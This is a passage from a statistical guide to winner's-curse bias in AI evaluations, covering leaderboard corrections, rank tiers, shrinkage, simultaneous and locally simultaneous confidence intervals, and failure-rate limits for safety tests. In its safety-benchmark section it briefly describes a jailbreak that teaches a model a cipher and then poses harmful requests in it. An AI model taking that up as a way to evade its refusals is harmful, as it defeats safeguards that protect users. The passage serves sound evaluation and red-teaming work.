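Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues on which they compared 173 models. (A "model" here includes the software that lets it work as an agent.) Two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. The bootstrap assigns an adjustment to each leaderboard position, and the tied leaders both get the average for the first two positions, 0.9 points. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.1 points. Both figures are smaller than the ordinary standard error of about 1.8 points, but seven of the 13 rises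 in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

To check the correction, they randomly split each benchmark's items into two halves 200 times. They picked the winner and computed its correction on one half, then scored the same model on the other. The absolute value of the average gap between the two scores, averaged over the benchmarks, was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. Gaps are larger here than on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer items. The improvement varied by benchmark. On LiveBench's instruction-following items, where each half had 25, the gap fell from 7.8 points to 3.2. On a 50-item airline customer-service test, the correction was too large, removing 5.9 points when the gap was 4.4.

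They also simulated 100 benchmarks with known true scores, using abilities and item difficulties fitted to SWE-bench Verified. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before correction and 0.21 after. Correcting with the ordinary bootstrap instead left it 0.46 points too high. The root-mean-square error, the typical size of the error in a single benchmark, fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction can't remove ordinary sampling noise.

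All these results treat the models' answers and the judges' verdicts as fixed. They also depend on the items being independent. When Xu and colleagues let issues from the same software repository vary together, the first-place adjustment on SWE-bench Verified barely changed. On a telecom customer-service test with three groups of items, letting items in the same group vary together raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though three groups are too few for a reliable estimate.

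### Rank intervals and tiers

The same resamples show how often each model takes each rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three models came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the resamples. Xu and colleagues turn these frequencies into an 80% *rank interval*, which runs from 1 to 6 for each of the top two models. They then form tiers by going down the leaderboard and adding models as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 models share the top tier, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in their top tier. They publish the score adjustments, rank frequencies, intervals and tiers as a report called RULER.

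The size of a tier depends heavily on the settings. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified grows to 29 models with 99% rank intervals, and shrinks to four with 80% intervals and resampling by repository. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals describe the resamples and don't guarantee coverage of the true ranks. Someone who needs a list that contains the best candidate with a stated probability should use a method built for that, such as the one *The Leaderboard Lottery* proposes, which is based on comparing every model with the best on the same items. In its simulations, calibrated to a public leaderboard, the reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task, while the list contained the best model at least 95% of the time.

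### Safety benchmarks and prompt pools

The 14 benchmarks measure how well models fix software, serve customers or follow instructions. Similar evidence for safety benchmarks is scarce. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) comes closest. It compares an attack's success rate at its best settings with its average across settings, using 100 harmful requests. One attack teaches the target model a cipher and then makes the request in that cipher. Against Mistral-7B, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests, while the average across settings was 16%.

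That gap reflects both luck and real differences, and Maple and colleagues don't separate them. Their published scores are enough to estimate the luck roughly. The second-best setting reached 80% and the third 70%, and the top two scores each have a standard error of about 4 points. If the top two settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be about 2.2 points too high on average, and less if the shared requests made the errors positively correlated. Nearly all of the gap between 81% and 16% is therefore real. But 81% understates the success rate of an attacker who can try all 36 settings, because at least one of them worked on each of the 100 requests.

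*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) avoids the inflation at this stage by choosing each attack's strongest settings on about 15 development prompts that it leaves out of the scored set. This choice is noisy because one pass over 15 prompts has a standard error of up to 13 points. The benchmark repeats the attacks and uses several models, but it may still pick settings that aren't the strongest.

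*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) examines the choice among about 100 candidate prompts for the same model. It reports that the candidates are so correlated that they behave like 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, and that the winner's score was inflated by up to 8.8 points on 100 items. These results are hard to reconcile. The standard error on 100 items is at most 5 points, so choosing among 3.5 independent candidates would inflate the winner's score by about 5 points at most. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither figure is a safe basis for a correction.

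### Shrinkage

The main alternative to resampling is *shrinkage*, which pulls every observed score towards the average of the group. The pull is stronger when noise can explain more of the spread between scores. If the true scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent with standard error s, the corrected version of an observed score x is

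μ + (x − μ) × τ²/(τ² + s²).

Evaluators rarely know μ and τ, but they can estimate them from the sweep, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. In the CROWDED sweep with evenly spaced rivals, the scores average 54.6% and have a variance of 7.6. Noise accounts for 6.25 (2.5²) of that variance, which leaves about 1.4 for real differences, so τ is about 1.2 points. The formula keeps 18% of the winner's 5.4-point lead over the average and gives 55.6%, close to the bootstrap's 55.4%.

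If the assumed distribution is right, 55.6% is the average true score of all checkpoints that would score 60% in such a sweep, whether they win or not. Knowing that a checkpoint won doesn't change this average, so the estimate needs no further correction for selection. Kessler makes the same point about Amazon's product experiments in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, again provided that the assumed distribution of true effects is correct.

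The statistician Bradley Efron popularized a version that doesn't assume a normal distribution of true scores, in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). If f is the density of the observed scores, then

corrected score = x + s² × (slope of log f at x).

Scores become rarer near the top of the range, so the slope there is negative and the formula lowers the score. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies the formula to a comparison of gene activity in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy people. The gene with the largest difference had a score of 5.29 standard errors, which the formula reduced to 4.09.

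Efron's method was designed for a large number of estimates. A sweep of 50 candidates gives little information about the slope at the winner's score, because few other scores are near it. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) also objects that a smooth curve fitted to the observed scores may be one that no distribution of true scores could produce. In that case, the formula's result isn't the average true score under any possible distribution.

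Even the simple normal version depends heavily on τ. In the CROWDED sweep, the corrected score is 54.6% if τ is zero, 57.3% if it is 2.5 points and 58.9% if it is 5 points. Fifty scores aren't enough to estimate τ precisely. A rough 95% interval is 0 to 2.4 points, which corresponds to corrected scores from 54.6% to 57.2%.

The result also depends on the comparison group, a problem Efron calls "relevance". Shrinking the best attack in the SPREAD-OUT sweep towards the average of all 50 gives 58.6%, because the weak attacks make the estimated true spread very large. The five leading attacks' scores differ by no more than noise would explain, so using only those five gives their average, 57.2%. A similar problem may explain why empirical Bayes did poorly in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, where it left 1.10 of the 1.41 points of excess. They fitted one distribution to all 173 models, whose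 abilities vary widely, and this produced little shrinkage among the closely matched leaders.

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out that the formulas assume independent errors. Checkpoints scored on the same items can have correlated errors. If the correlation is 0.5, only half of the noise variance contributes to the differences between their scores, so more of the observed spread must be real. Allowing for this raises the winner's corrected score from 55.6% to 57.8%. The bootstrap accounts for correlation without a separate adjustment because it resamples whole rows, which makes it the better default for a sweep on shared items with a few dozen candidates.

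### From a corrected score to an interval

Moving the ordinary interval down by the estimated excess corrects only for the average of the winner's error. For the CROWDED sweep, this would give 55.4 ± 4.9. Coverage also depends on how widely the error varies. With 50 equally good candidates, 95% of the winner's errors lie between 1.5 and 3.3 standard errors, so an interval less than half as wide as the ordinary one would be enough, but the full width is necessary when there is one clear leader. The evaluator often can't tell from the observed scores which situation applies.

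In intermediate cases, the shifted interval can miss too often. Suppose one attack truly leads 1,000 equally good rivals by 3 standard errors. It wins about 41% of sweeps, usually with a modest error. A rival wins the rest, typically with an error above 3 standard errors. Across all sweeps, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by about 2.3 standard errors on average. Even if the evaluator knew this average exactly and subtracted it, the interval would contain the winner's true score only about 91% of the time. In most of the misses, the true leader has won and the shifted interval lies entirely below its true score. The winner's ordinary upper limit was valid before the shift, but moving it down removed that guarantee.

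In practice the adjustment is also an estimate, and it tends to be smallest when the winner has been luckiest, because a lucky winner appears to have a larger lead. In the simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment removed most of the bias but, judging from the figures, increased the standard deviation of the winner's error from about 1.4 to 1.5 points.

Shrinkage, by contrast, can give intervals that are far too narrow. The standard formula gives 55.6 ± 2.1 for the CROWDED winner, but it treats the estimate of τ as exact. For the five leading attacks in the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the estimate of τ is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. Even with the correct τ, the 95% coverage is an average over candidates drawn from the assumed distribution. If a checkpoint's true score is exceptional, its estimate is still pulled towards the average, and its interval may rarely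 contain the true score.

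## Intervals that cover every candidate at once

An evaluator can get a valid interval for the winner without modelling how it was chosen, by computing *simultaneous intervals* for all the candidates in the sweep. These are wide enough that, in 95% of repetitions, every interval contains its candidate's true score. The winner is one of the candidates, so its interval contains its true score in at least those repetitions.

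### Why the selection rule doesn't matter

The reported interval can be wrong only if at least one interval in the sweep is wrong. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, write this as an inequality:

P(the reported candidate's interval misses) ≤ P(at least one of the m intervals misses).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the evaluator picked the candidate. If it is at most 5%, the guarantee holds for the highest scorer, for a runner-up the team preferred because it was cheaper to run, and for a candidate someone chose after looking at all fifty scores, for reasons nobody wrote down.

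The list of candidates does matter, because it has to include everything the team might have reported. A team that scores 50 checkpoints with four different judges, then reports the best combination, has 200 candidates. Abandoned runs count as well if a good score would have put them in the report. (If nobody knows the exact number, an upper bound on it will do.)

### The Bonferroni correction

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% error allowance equally among the m candidates, so each interval may miss with probability 0.05/m. The chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%. This holds no matter how the candidates' errors are correlated.

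With m = 50, each interval may miss the true value 0.1% of the time, or 0.05% at each end. Under a normal distribution, the interval therefore extends 3.29 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. In both example sweeps, the winner's interval is 60 ± 8.2 points, or 51.8% to 68.2%, instead of 60 ± 4.9. A lower limit alone can use the full 0.1% at one end, so it is 3.09 standard errors below the estimate, at 52.3%.

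The new interval is an improvement for the CROWDED sweep because it contains 55%, the rate that all fifty checkpoints might share. A developer who requires a true safe-response rate of at least 55% would have released the winner based on the ordinary one-sided limit of 55.9%, but not based on the corrected limit.

For the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the correction is larger than it needs to be. If the red team had run only the five leading attacks, the multiplier would have been 2.58 and the interval 53.6% to 66.4%. The 45 weak attacks widen the interval by 1.8 points on each side, although none of them could plausibly have won. The team can't simply leave them out of the count after seeing their scores, because the size of the correction would then depend on the data. Locally simultaneous inference is a valid way to leave out weak attacks after seeing the scores.

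The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. For 500 candidates it is 3.89, which gives a half-width of 9.7 points, so counting 50 candidates as 500 widens the interval by only 1.5 points on each side. But restoring the original half-width of 4.9 points for 50 candidates would take 2.8 times as many items, or about 1,130 per candidate.

If the errors are independent, the *Šidák correction* replaces the sum of the error chances with an exact calculation. Each interval then has coverage 0.95^(1/m), since m independent intervals with that coverage are all correct 95% of the time. This makes the intervals only slightly narrower, with the multiplier falling from 3.29 to 3.28 for m = 50.

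### Using the correlation between candidates

Both corrections are much more conservative when candidates make the same errors. If all fifty checkpoints behave identically, there is effectively only one candidate, and 1.96 standard errors would be enough. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2022) show in *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap* that the actual error rate of a Šidák-type correction with m identical candidates is about 0.05/m, which for m = 50 is 0.1% instead of the permitted 5%.

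The *maximal-z method* adapts to the correlation. A candidate's z is its error divided by its standard error. In each repetition of the sweep, one candidate has the largest z in absolute value. If q is the level that this largest value stays below in 95% of repetitions, then the intervals

observed score ± q × standard error

are all correct together 95% of the time.

The table gives q for 50 candidates when every pair has the same correlation. The second column shows how often two checkpoints with 60% pass rates get different verdicts on the same item at that correlation.

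| Correlation | Items with different verdicts | q | Half-width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 3.28 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 3.14 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 2.59 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.96 | 4.9 |

Testing every candidate on the same items therefore narrows the interval only slightly unless the candidates are very similar. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run may well disagree on only 5% of items. Fifty unrelated jailbreaks probably won't be that similar, so Bonferroni intervals for them are only slightly wider than necessary.

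In practice the evaluator doesn't know the correlations, but can estimate q from a table with one row per item and one column per candidate. The usual method is the *multiplier bootstrap*, whose theory for large numbers of candidates goes back to *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012).

1. Compute each candidate's observed score and standard error.
2. Subtract each candidate's observed score from all the entries in its column. What remains is each item's deviation from the average.
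3. Draw one random number from a standard normal distribution for each item, and multiply that item's whole row by it.
4. Add up each column, then divide by the number of items times the candidate's standard error. This gives a simulated z for every candidate.
5. Record the largest simulated z, ignoring signs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times. The value that 95% of the recorded numbers stay below is the estimate of q.

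Multiplying a whole row by one number preserves the correlations, just as resampling whole rows does. If the test contains groups of related items, such as ten rewordings of one request, the evaluator should draw one number per group and compute the standard errors by group. For a lower limit alone, the evaluator keeps the signs in step 5 and records the largest positive z.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the differences between candidates' scores. Like Bonferroni, the method therefore ignores how far behind a rival is, so the 45 weak attacks still count toward the width of the intervals.

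Chernozhukov and colleagues review proofs that the multiplier bootstrap gives the right coverage as the number of items grows, even with far more candidates than items and with any correlations. They also apply it to a candidate that the researcher picked from the data. But the proofs say little about a 400-item test. For bounded scores, their limit on the error in the estimated probabilities is an unspecified constant times

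(log⁵(mN)/N)^(1/4),

where N is the number of items. With m = 50 and N = 400 this expression is 3.9, and an error in a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used simulations to test a related method that resamples the items, with intervals for the differences between 3 to 20 candidates. On pass/fail data, all the intervals were correct in 78% of simulations with 15 items and 95% with 100. In the worst scenario, the figure was 3%. The Šidák correction never fell below 92% on the same pass/fail data, and the resampling method had an advantage only from around 200 items. A variant in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Data Using the Gaussian Kinematic Formula* (2019) recomputes the standard errors in every bootstrap draw to imitate small samples more closely. Bonferroni or Šidák is still the safer choice on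 a test with fewer than 200 items.

Simultaneous lower limits also help when candidates were tested on different numbers of items and the evaluator wants a lower limit on the largest true score in the sweep. Suppose one of 50 attacks succeeded on 60% of 100 requests and another on 58% of 400. With the Bonferroni multiplier of 3.09, their lower limits are 44.9% and 50.4%. Because all the limits hold at once, the red team can state that the strongest attack succeeds at least 50.4% of the time, even though this limit comes from an attack that didn't have the highest observed score.

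### Correcting only the end that selection affects

Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, criticise corrections that keep the interval centred on the winner's score. Because that centre is too high, the interval has to extend far down to reach the true score, and it then extends equally far up, where the extra width adds little coverage. They simulated 100 equally good candidates and found the narrowest interval centred on the winner's score that still had the right coverage. Even this ideal interval, which an evaluator couldn't compute in practice, was wider on average than an alternative with a different centre.

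The Bonferroni interval is wasteful in the same way. With 50 equally good candidates and independent errors, it contains the winner's true score 97.5% of the time instead of 95%. When it misses, the interval almost always lies above the true score, so the allowance for misses below it goes unused.

Benjamini and colleagues propose intervals that are *simultaneous over the selected*, meaning that they have to be correct together only for the k candidates the evaluator reports. The method relies on those candidates having the highest scores. It assigns a share δ of the 5% error allowance to the lower ends and the rest to the upper ends. Each lower end may be too high with probability δ × 0.05/m, as in a Bonferroni correction for all m candidates. Each upper end may be too low with probability (1 − δ) × 0.05/k, which corrects for only the k reported.

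For a single winner out of 50, with the allowance split equally between the two ends, the interval runs from 3.29 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, the same upper end as the ordinary 95% interval. In both example sweeps, the interval is 51.8% to 64.9%, which is 13.1 points long, compared with 16.5 for Bonferroni. The best split is slightly unequal, but it would shorten the interval by less than 0.1 points.

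The upper end needs no correction for the other 49 candidates. It is too low only when the winner's estimate falls unusually far below its true value, and an error in that direction makes a candidate less likely to win. So the chance that a given candidate wins and has an upper end that is too low is at most 2.5% of its chance of winning. The chances of winning add up to 1, so the chance that the winner's upper end is too low is at most 2.5%.

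This proof requires independent errors, and sweeps on shared items break that requirement. If the shared items happen to be hard, every score is low, and a candidate whose score is far below its true value may be as likely to win as ever. For a single winner and equal standard errors, however, the ordinary upper limit and Bonferroni's lower limit are both valid under any correlation, so the interval from 51.8% to 64.9% also holds for shared items.

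An evaluator with enough items can also replace the lower end with the one from the maximal-z method. At a correlation of 0.9, the interval becomes 53.5% to 64.9%, only 1.6 points wider than the uncorrected one.

The version for several reported candidates suits a red team that publishes its top five attacks. Each interval extends 3.29 standard errors down and 2.58 up, and a reader can pick any of the five without further correction. This version does require independence, so if the attacks are tested on shared items, it is safer to use 3.29 in both directions.

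### Rates near 0 or 100%

Safety tests often produce very few failures, which makes the normal approximation unreliable. A checkpoint with no failures in 400 requests has an estimated standard error of zero. Multiplying that by 3.29 still gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the checkpoint is perfectly safe.

Arawjo measured the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals on small pass/fail tests with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. The normal interval contained the true rate 83% of the time on average and 17% in the worst case. The Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one, averaged 95% and never fell below 91%. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval averaged 98% and never fell below 95%.

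The exact method sets the upper limit at the true failure rate that would produce the observed number of failures, or fewer, with probability 0.05. To correct for selection among m candidates, the evaluator lowers that probability to 0.05/m. Suppose a team picks the best of 50 checkpoints, which had 2 failures in 400 requests. The upper limit needs correcting because the team selected the checkpoint for having few failures. The corrected probability is 0.05/50, or 0.1%, and 2 or fewer failures would occur that often if the true failure rate were 2.8%, so the upper limit is 2.8%.

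Exact intervals still need the correction for selection. Suppose all 50 checkpoints have a true failure rate of 1% and independent errors. In about 60% of sweeps, at least one checkpoint has no failures in 400 requests and is selected as the best. Its uncorrected exact upper limit is 0.75%, which is below the true rate. The corrected limit is 1.7%, which is above it.

Two other methods also handle graded scores, such as the share of ten answers to a request that were harmful. They assume only that the items are independent and the scores lie between 0 and 1. *Hoeffding's inequality* puts the one-sided limit at a distance of

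√(ln(1/a)/(2n))

from the observed score, where a is the permitted error probability and n the number of items. This distance is the same for every observed score, so it can't take advantage of how little a rate near zero varies.

*Betting-based intervals* do better. For each possible failure rate p, imagine a gambler who bets that failures are rarer than p. Each item multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(p − x), where x is the item's failure score and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is p or higher, the money can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 times the starting amount is at most 0.1%. The evaluator rules out every p for which the money reaches that amount. The table uses bets fixed in advance for each p.

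| Method | Upper limit on the failure rate, one checkpoint chosen in advance | Upper limit, winner of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Wilson | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Exact binomial | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Betting | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Hoeffding | 6.6% | 9.8% |

All limits are one-sided, at 95% confidence, for 2 failures in 400. A developer who requires a failure rate below 2% would approve the winner using the corrected normal limit but reject it using the exact one. Hoeffding's limit is too loose to be useful here.

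For pass/fail scores near 0 or 100%, the exact method with a Bonferroni correction is a better default than Wilson. Betting-based limits are a reasonable choice for graded scores. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson for a single model because the exact interval is wider than necessary. That advice does not apply to heavily corrected intervals, because Wilson's lower limit can be too high. For example, if an attack succeeded once in 400 requests, Wilson's lower limit for its success rate, corrected for 50 candidates, is about 0.02%. An attack with that true success rate would succeed at least once in 400 requests about 8% of the time, but the correction requires that chance to be at most 0.1%.

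The multiplier bootstrap doesn't solve the problem. It divides by zero for a candidate with no failures, and for a candidate with two it simulates symmetric normal errors although the real ones are strongly skewed. With Bonferroni and the exact method, showing that the winner of 50 checkpoints fails less than 1% of the time takes 688 requests with no failures, compared with 299 for one checkpoint chosen in advance.

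## Correcting only for candidates that could have won

The Bonferroni interval for the winner of the SPREAD-OUT sweep is 60 ± 8.2 points. It corrects for all 50 attacks, although 45 of them trail by 50 points. With *locally simultaneous inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, The Annals of Statistics, 2024), an evaluator can look at the scores, drop the candidates that had no realistic chance of winning and correct only for the rest. This narrows the interval to 60 ± 6.5 points.

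Dropping candidates after seeing their scores can easily make the interval too narrow. Suppose a team scores 50 equally good checkpoints, keeps the top five and applies a Bonferroni correction for five. The interval extends 2.58 standard errors each way, so it contains the winner's true score only if none of the 50 errors exceeds 2.58 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.995^50, or about 78%. The correction is too small because the 45 dropped checkpoints were as likely to win as the five the team kept. Locally simultaneous inference drops a candidate only if it trails by a very wide margin, and reserves a small part of the error allowance for the chance that it drops one wrongly.

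### The procedure

The total error allowance is α, and the part set aside for screening is ν (the Greek letter nu). Zrnic and Fithian mostly set ν to a tenth of α, so for the α of 5% used here, ν is 0.5%.

1. Find q, the half-width at which simultaneous intervals for all m candidates would all be correct with probability at least 1 − ν.
2. Keep every candidate whose observed score is within 4q of the winner's. These candidates, including the winner, are the *plausible set*.
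3. Compute simultaneous intervals for the plausible set alone, using the remaining allowance α − ν, and report the winner's.

With 50 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, each interval in step 1 may miss with probability 0.5%/50, or 0.01%, so q is 3.89 standard errors. The screening margin, 4q, is therefore 15.6 standard errors, or 38.9 points.

In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the 45 weak attacks trail by more than the margin and drop out. The remaining five share an allowance of 4.5%, so each gets 0.9%, which corresponds to 2.61 standard errors. The winner's interval is 60 ± 6.5, or 53.5% to 66.5%. If the team had run only those five attacks and divided the whole 5% among them, the interval would have been 60 ± 6.4, so including the 45 weak attacks widened it by about a tenth of a point on each side.

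With 4,995 hopeless attacks, the margin would rise to 48.9 points, still less than 50, and the interval would stay at ± 6.5. The full Bonferroni correction for 5,000 attacks would give ± 11.0.

In the CROWDED sweep, the weakest checkpoint trails by only 10 points, so none of the checkpoints is excluded. Dividing 4.5% among all 50 gives ± 8.3, which is slightly wider than the plain Bonferroni interval. A refinement described below narrows it back to ± 8.2.

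The table shows how the half-width of the winner's confidence interval depends on the number of candidates that remain, for a sweep of 50 candidates with a standard error of 2.5 points.

| Candidates in the plausible set | Half-width, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 8.2 |

Even a winner with no plausible rival gets a margin of 5.0 points instead of the uncorrected 4.9, because the screening uses part of the error allowance. Most of the improvement comes from cutting the list to a handful of candidates. Dropping 30 of the 50 narrows the margin by only 0.6 points.

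### Why the interval is still valid

The plausible set depends on the observed scores, so the usual guarantee for simultaneous intervals doesn't apply to it directly. Zrnic and Fithian solve this problem with a second set, the contenders, which depends only on the true scores. The contenders are all the candidates that could win if every observed score fell within q of its true score. The evaluator never learns which candidates these are, but they are the same in every repetition of the sweep.

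Call a sweep well-behaved if every observed score really is within q of its true score. By the choice of q, at least 99.5% of sweeps are well-behaved. In a well-behaved sweep:

- The winner is a contender, by definition.
- Every contender is in the plausible set. A contender's true score can't be more than 2q below the highest true score, or it would lose even if it scored q too high and the best candidate scored q too low. Its observed score is at most q lower again, which is 3q below the highest true score. The winner's observed score is at most q above the highest true score. The gap between the two observed scores is therefore at most 4q.

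The winner is therefore one of the contenders, all of which are in the plausible set. Suppose someone knew the contenders and computed simultaneous intervals for exactly that list, with an error allowance of 4.5%. Because the list is fixed, the usual guarantee applies, and the chance that at least one of these intervals misses its true value is at most 4.5%.

The evaluator corrects for all the contenders and perhaps other candidates. Adding candidates to a simultaneous correction never narrows an interval. Zrnic and Fithian call this property monotonicity, and both Bonferroni and maximal-z intervals have it. So in a well-behaved sweep, the evaluator's interval for the winner contains the one the better-informed person would have computed.

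The evaluator's interval can therefore miss only if the sweep isn't well-behaved (probability at most 0.5%) or one of the contenders' intervals misses (at most 4.5%), so the probability of a miss is at most 5%. With Bonferroni corrections in both steps, this bound holds however the candidates' errors are correlated.

### A version that is never wider than the full correction

Zrnic and Fithian also prove that the evaluator can compute the half-width for the plausible set at 4.5% and the half-width for all 50 candidates at 5%, then report the smaller. Choosing the narrower of two intervals after seeing the data would normally reduce coverage, but it doesn't here.

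Because the list of contenders is fixed, one of the two corrections is always the smaller one for that list. If it is the correction at 4.5%, the argument above applies. If it is the full correction, which extends 3.29 standard errors, all 50 intervals are correct in at least 95% of sweeps. In those sweeps every score is within 3.29 standard errors of the truth, and therefore within 3.89, so the sweep is also well-behaved. The screening then needs no allowance of its own.

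This argument requires intervals centred on the observed scores and a screening step that uses wider intervals of the same kind. Under those conditions, an evaluator who planned a full correction loses nothing by correcting only for the candidates that could have won. With Bonferroni and 50 candidates, the interval is narrower than under the full correction if screening removes at least six candidates.

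### Avoiding the normal approximation

The screening step relies on the normal distribution for events with a probability of 0.01%, and the approximation is least trustworthy that far from the centre. Zrnic and Fithian give another version for any scores between 0 and 1, as long as the items are independent. It replaces q with a half-width from Hoeffding's inequality,

w = √(ln(2m/ν)/(2n)),

where n is the number of items, and keeps every candidate within 4w of the top score. For 50 candidates and 400 items, w is 11.1 points and the margin is 44.5.

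For the final interval, the evaluator can then use any method that is valid for a single candidate, with an error probability of (α − ν)/k, where k is the size of the plausible set. Hoeffding's wide intervals therefore affect only the screening. In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, k is still 5, and an exact binomial interval with an error probability of 0.9% runs from about 53% to 66%. For graded scores, a betting-based interval would work in place of the binomial one.

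This version's intervals can be wider than those from the full correction. Its final intervals can also have a different shape from the ones used for screening, so they can all be correct even if the sweep was not well-behaved. If no candidates drop out, the evaluator has to divide 4.5% among the 50 candidates instead of 5%. In the CROWDED sweep, the penalty is about 0.1 points, which is small if there was a real chance of dropping many candidates.

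The SPREAD-OUT sweep has barely enough items per attack to exclude the weak attacks from the correction. With 300 items per attack, the Hoeffding margin would be 51 points and all 45 weak attacks would stay in. Sharper inequalities give smaller margins, and Zrnic and Fithian use one of these, Bentkus's inequality, in their experiments.

### How wide the margin is in practice

Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The table assumes 50 candidates, independent items and scores near 50%.

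| Items per candidate | Normal margin, in points | Hoeffding margin, in points | Half-width, full correction | Half-width, five candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.8 | 89.0 | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 38.9 | 44.5 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2,500 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Many safety tests have a few hundred items, and at that size a candidate drops out of the correction only if it trails the best observed score by around 40 points. A sweep of neighbouring checkpoints, or of small variations on one attack, will rarely contain a candidate that far behind. Among 50 equally good candidates, the best and worst observed scores typically differ by about 4.5 standard errors, far less than the 15.6 standard errors needed to exclude one.

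Public leaderboards can be affected too. Xu and colleagues compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 items and a top score of 79.2%. With ν at 0.5%, the Hoeffding margin is 42.2 points, so the correction would still include every model that scored above 37%.

Collecting more items doesn't necessarily help in a crowded sweep. If the spread of the 50 checkpoints is due to luck, it shrinks as fast as the margin does, and no checkpoint ever drops out. If the spread is real and the scores stay the same, the first checkpoint drops out at about 6,100 items under the normal version. At 10,000 items, if the rivals' scores are evenly spaced, 12 of the 50 have dropped out, but this narrows the interval only from ± 1.65 points to ± 1.62.

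The margin is so wide because the proof allows for worst-case errors twice. In the actual sweep, the winner may have scored q too high and the rival q too low. In another possible sweep, the errors may go the other way and let the rival win. If the errors are independent, the gap between two scores has a standard error of only 3.5 points, so a margin of 38.9 points is 11 standard errors.

The cutoff is also abrupt. If the 45 weak attacks had scored 21% instead of 10%, they would trail by 39 points and drop out, leaving an interval of ± 6.5. At 22%, they would all stay and the interval would be ± 8.2, though neither score gives an attack a realistic chance of beating one at 60%. In their later paper, Zrnic and Fithian describe this as the method's most conservative case, and their zoom correction replaces the cutoff with a gradual discount.

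Changing ν has little effect on the margin. Raising ν from 1% of the allowance to 30% lowers the normal margin for 50 candidates from 44.2 points to 36.2 and increases the half-width with five candidates kept from 6.4 to 6.7. In simulations with 100 candidates, Zrnic and Fithian found that a small ν was best when many candidates were close to the winner, since screening couldn't remove them. A larger ν sometimes worked better when the winner stood out. The evaluator has to choose ν before seeing the scores.

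### Screening on differences instead of scores

The proof works for any screening event with probability at least 1 − ν. The simplest choice is to require each score to be close to its true score. Zrnic and Fithian expect that better choices exist but leave finding them as an open problem. For two candidates, they give one based on the difference between the scores, which keeps the runner-up only if it trails by less than 2√2 times the half-width for a single candidate. With ν at 0.5%, that margin is 7.9 standard errors, compared with 12.1 under the general rule.

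The same reasoning applies to larger sweeps. Let d be a half-width such that, with probability at least 99.5%, the observed difference between every pair of candidates is within d of the true difference. Then a contender's true score is at most d below the highest, and its observed score is at most 2d below the winner's. The evaluator can therefore keep only the candidates whose observed scores are within 2d of the top score.

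Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them makes d 4.61 times the standard error of a difference. When candidates share items, that standard error can be small. If every pair of candidates has the same correlation, the margins for 400 items are:

| Correlation between candidates | Margin from single scores, in points | Margin from differences, in points |
|---|---|---|
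| 0 | 38.9 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 38.9 | 23.0 |
| 0.9 | 38.9 | 10.3 |

An evaluator with item-by-item results can compute the standard error of each difference directly. This is a large improvement for a sweep of very similar checkpoints, though in the CROWDED sweep the weakest checkpoint would narrowly remain a candidate even at a correlation of 0.9. The guarantee that the interval is never wider than under the full correction doesn't automatically carry over, because it depends on screening single scores.

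### Lower limits and uneven intervals

An evaluator who needs only a lower limit can assign the whole 4.5% to that side in the last step. For the SPREAD-OUT winner, this puts the limit 2.37 standard errors below the score, at 54.1%, compared with 52.3% under the full Bonferroni correction and 55.9% with no correction. In the CROWDED sweep, the lower limit is 52.2%, slightly worse than the full correction's 52.3%, because the screening still has to allow for errors in both directions.

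Zrnic and Fithian suggest combining their method with uneven intervals like those of Benjamini and colleagues. When all the standard errors are equal, a simple combination is already available, because the winner's ordinary upper limit needs no correction. The evaluator can allot a 2.5% error probability to that limit and 2.5% to a locally simultaneous lower limit, using a tenth of the lower limit's share for screening.

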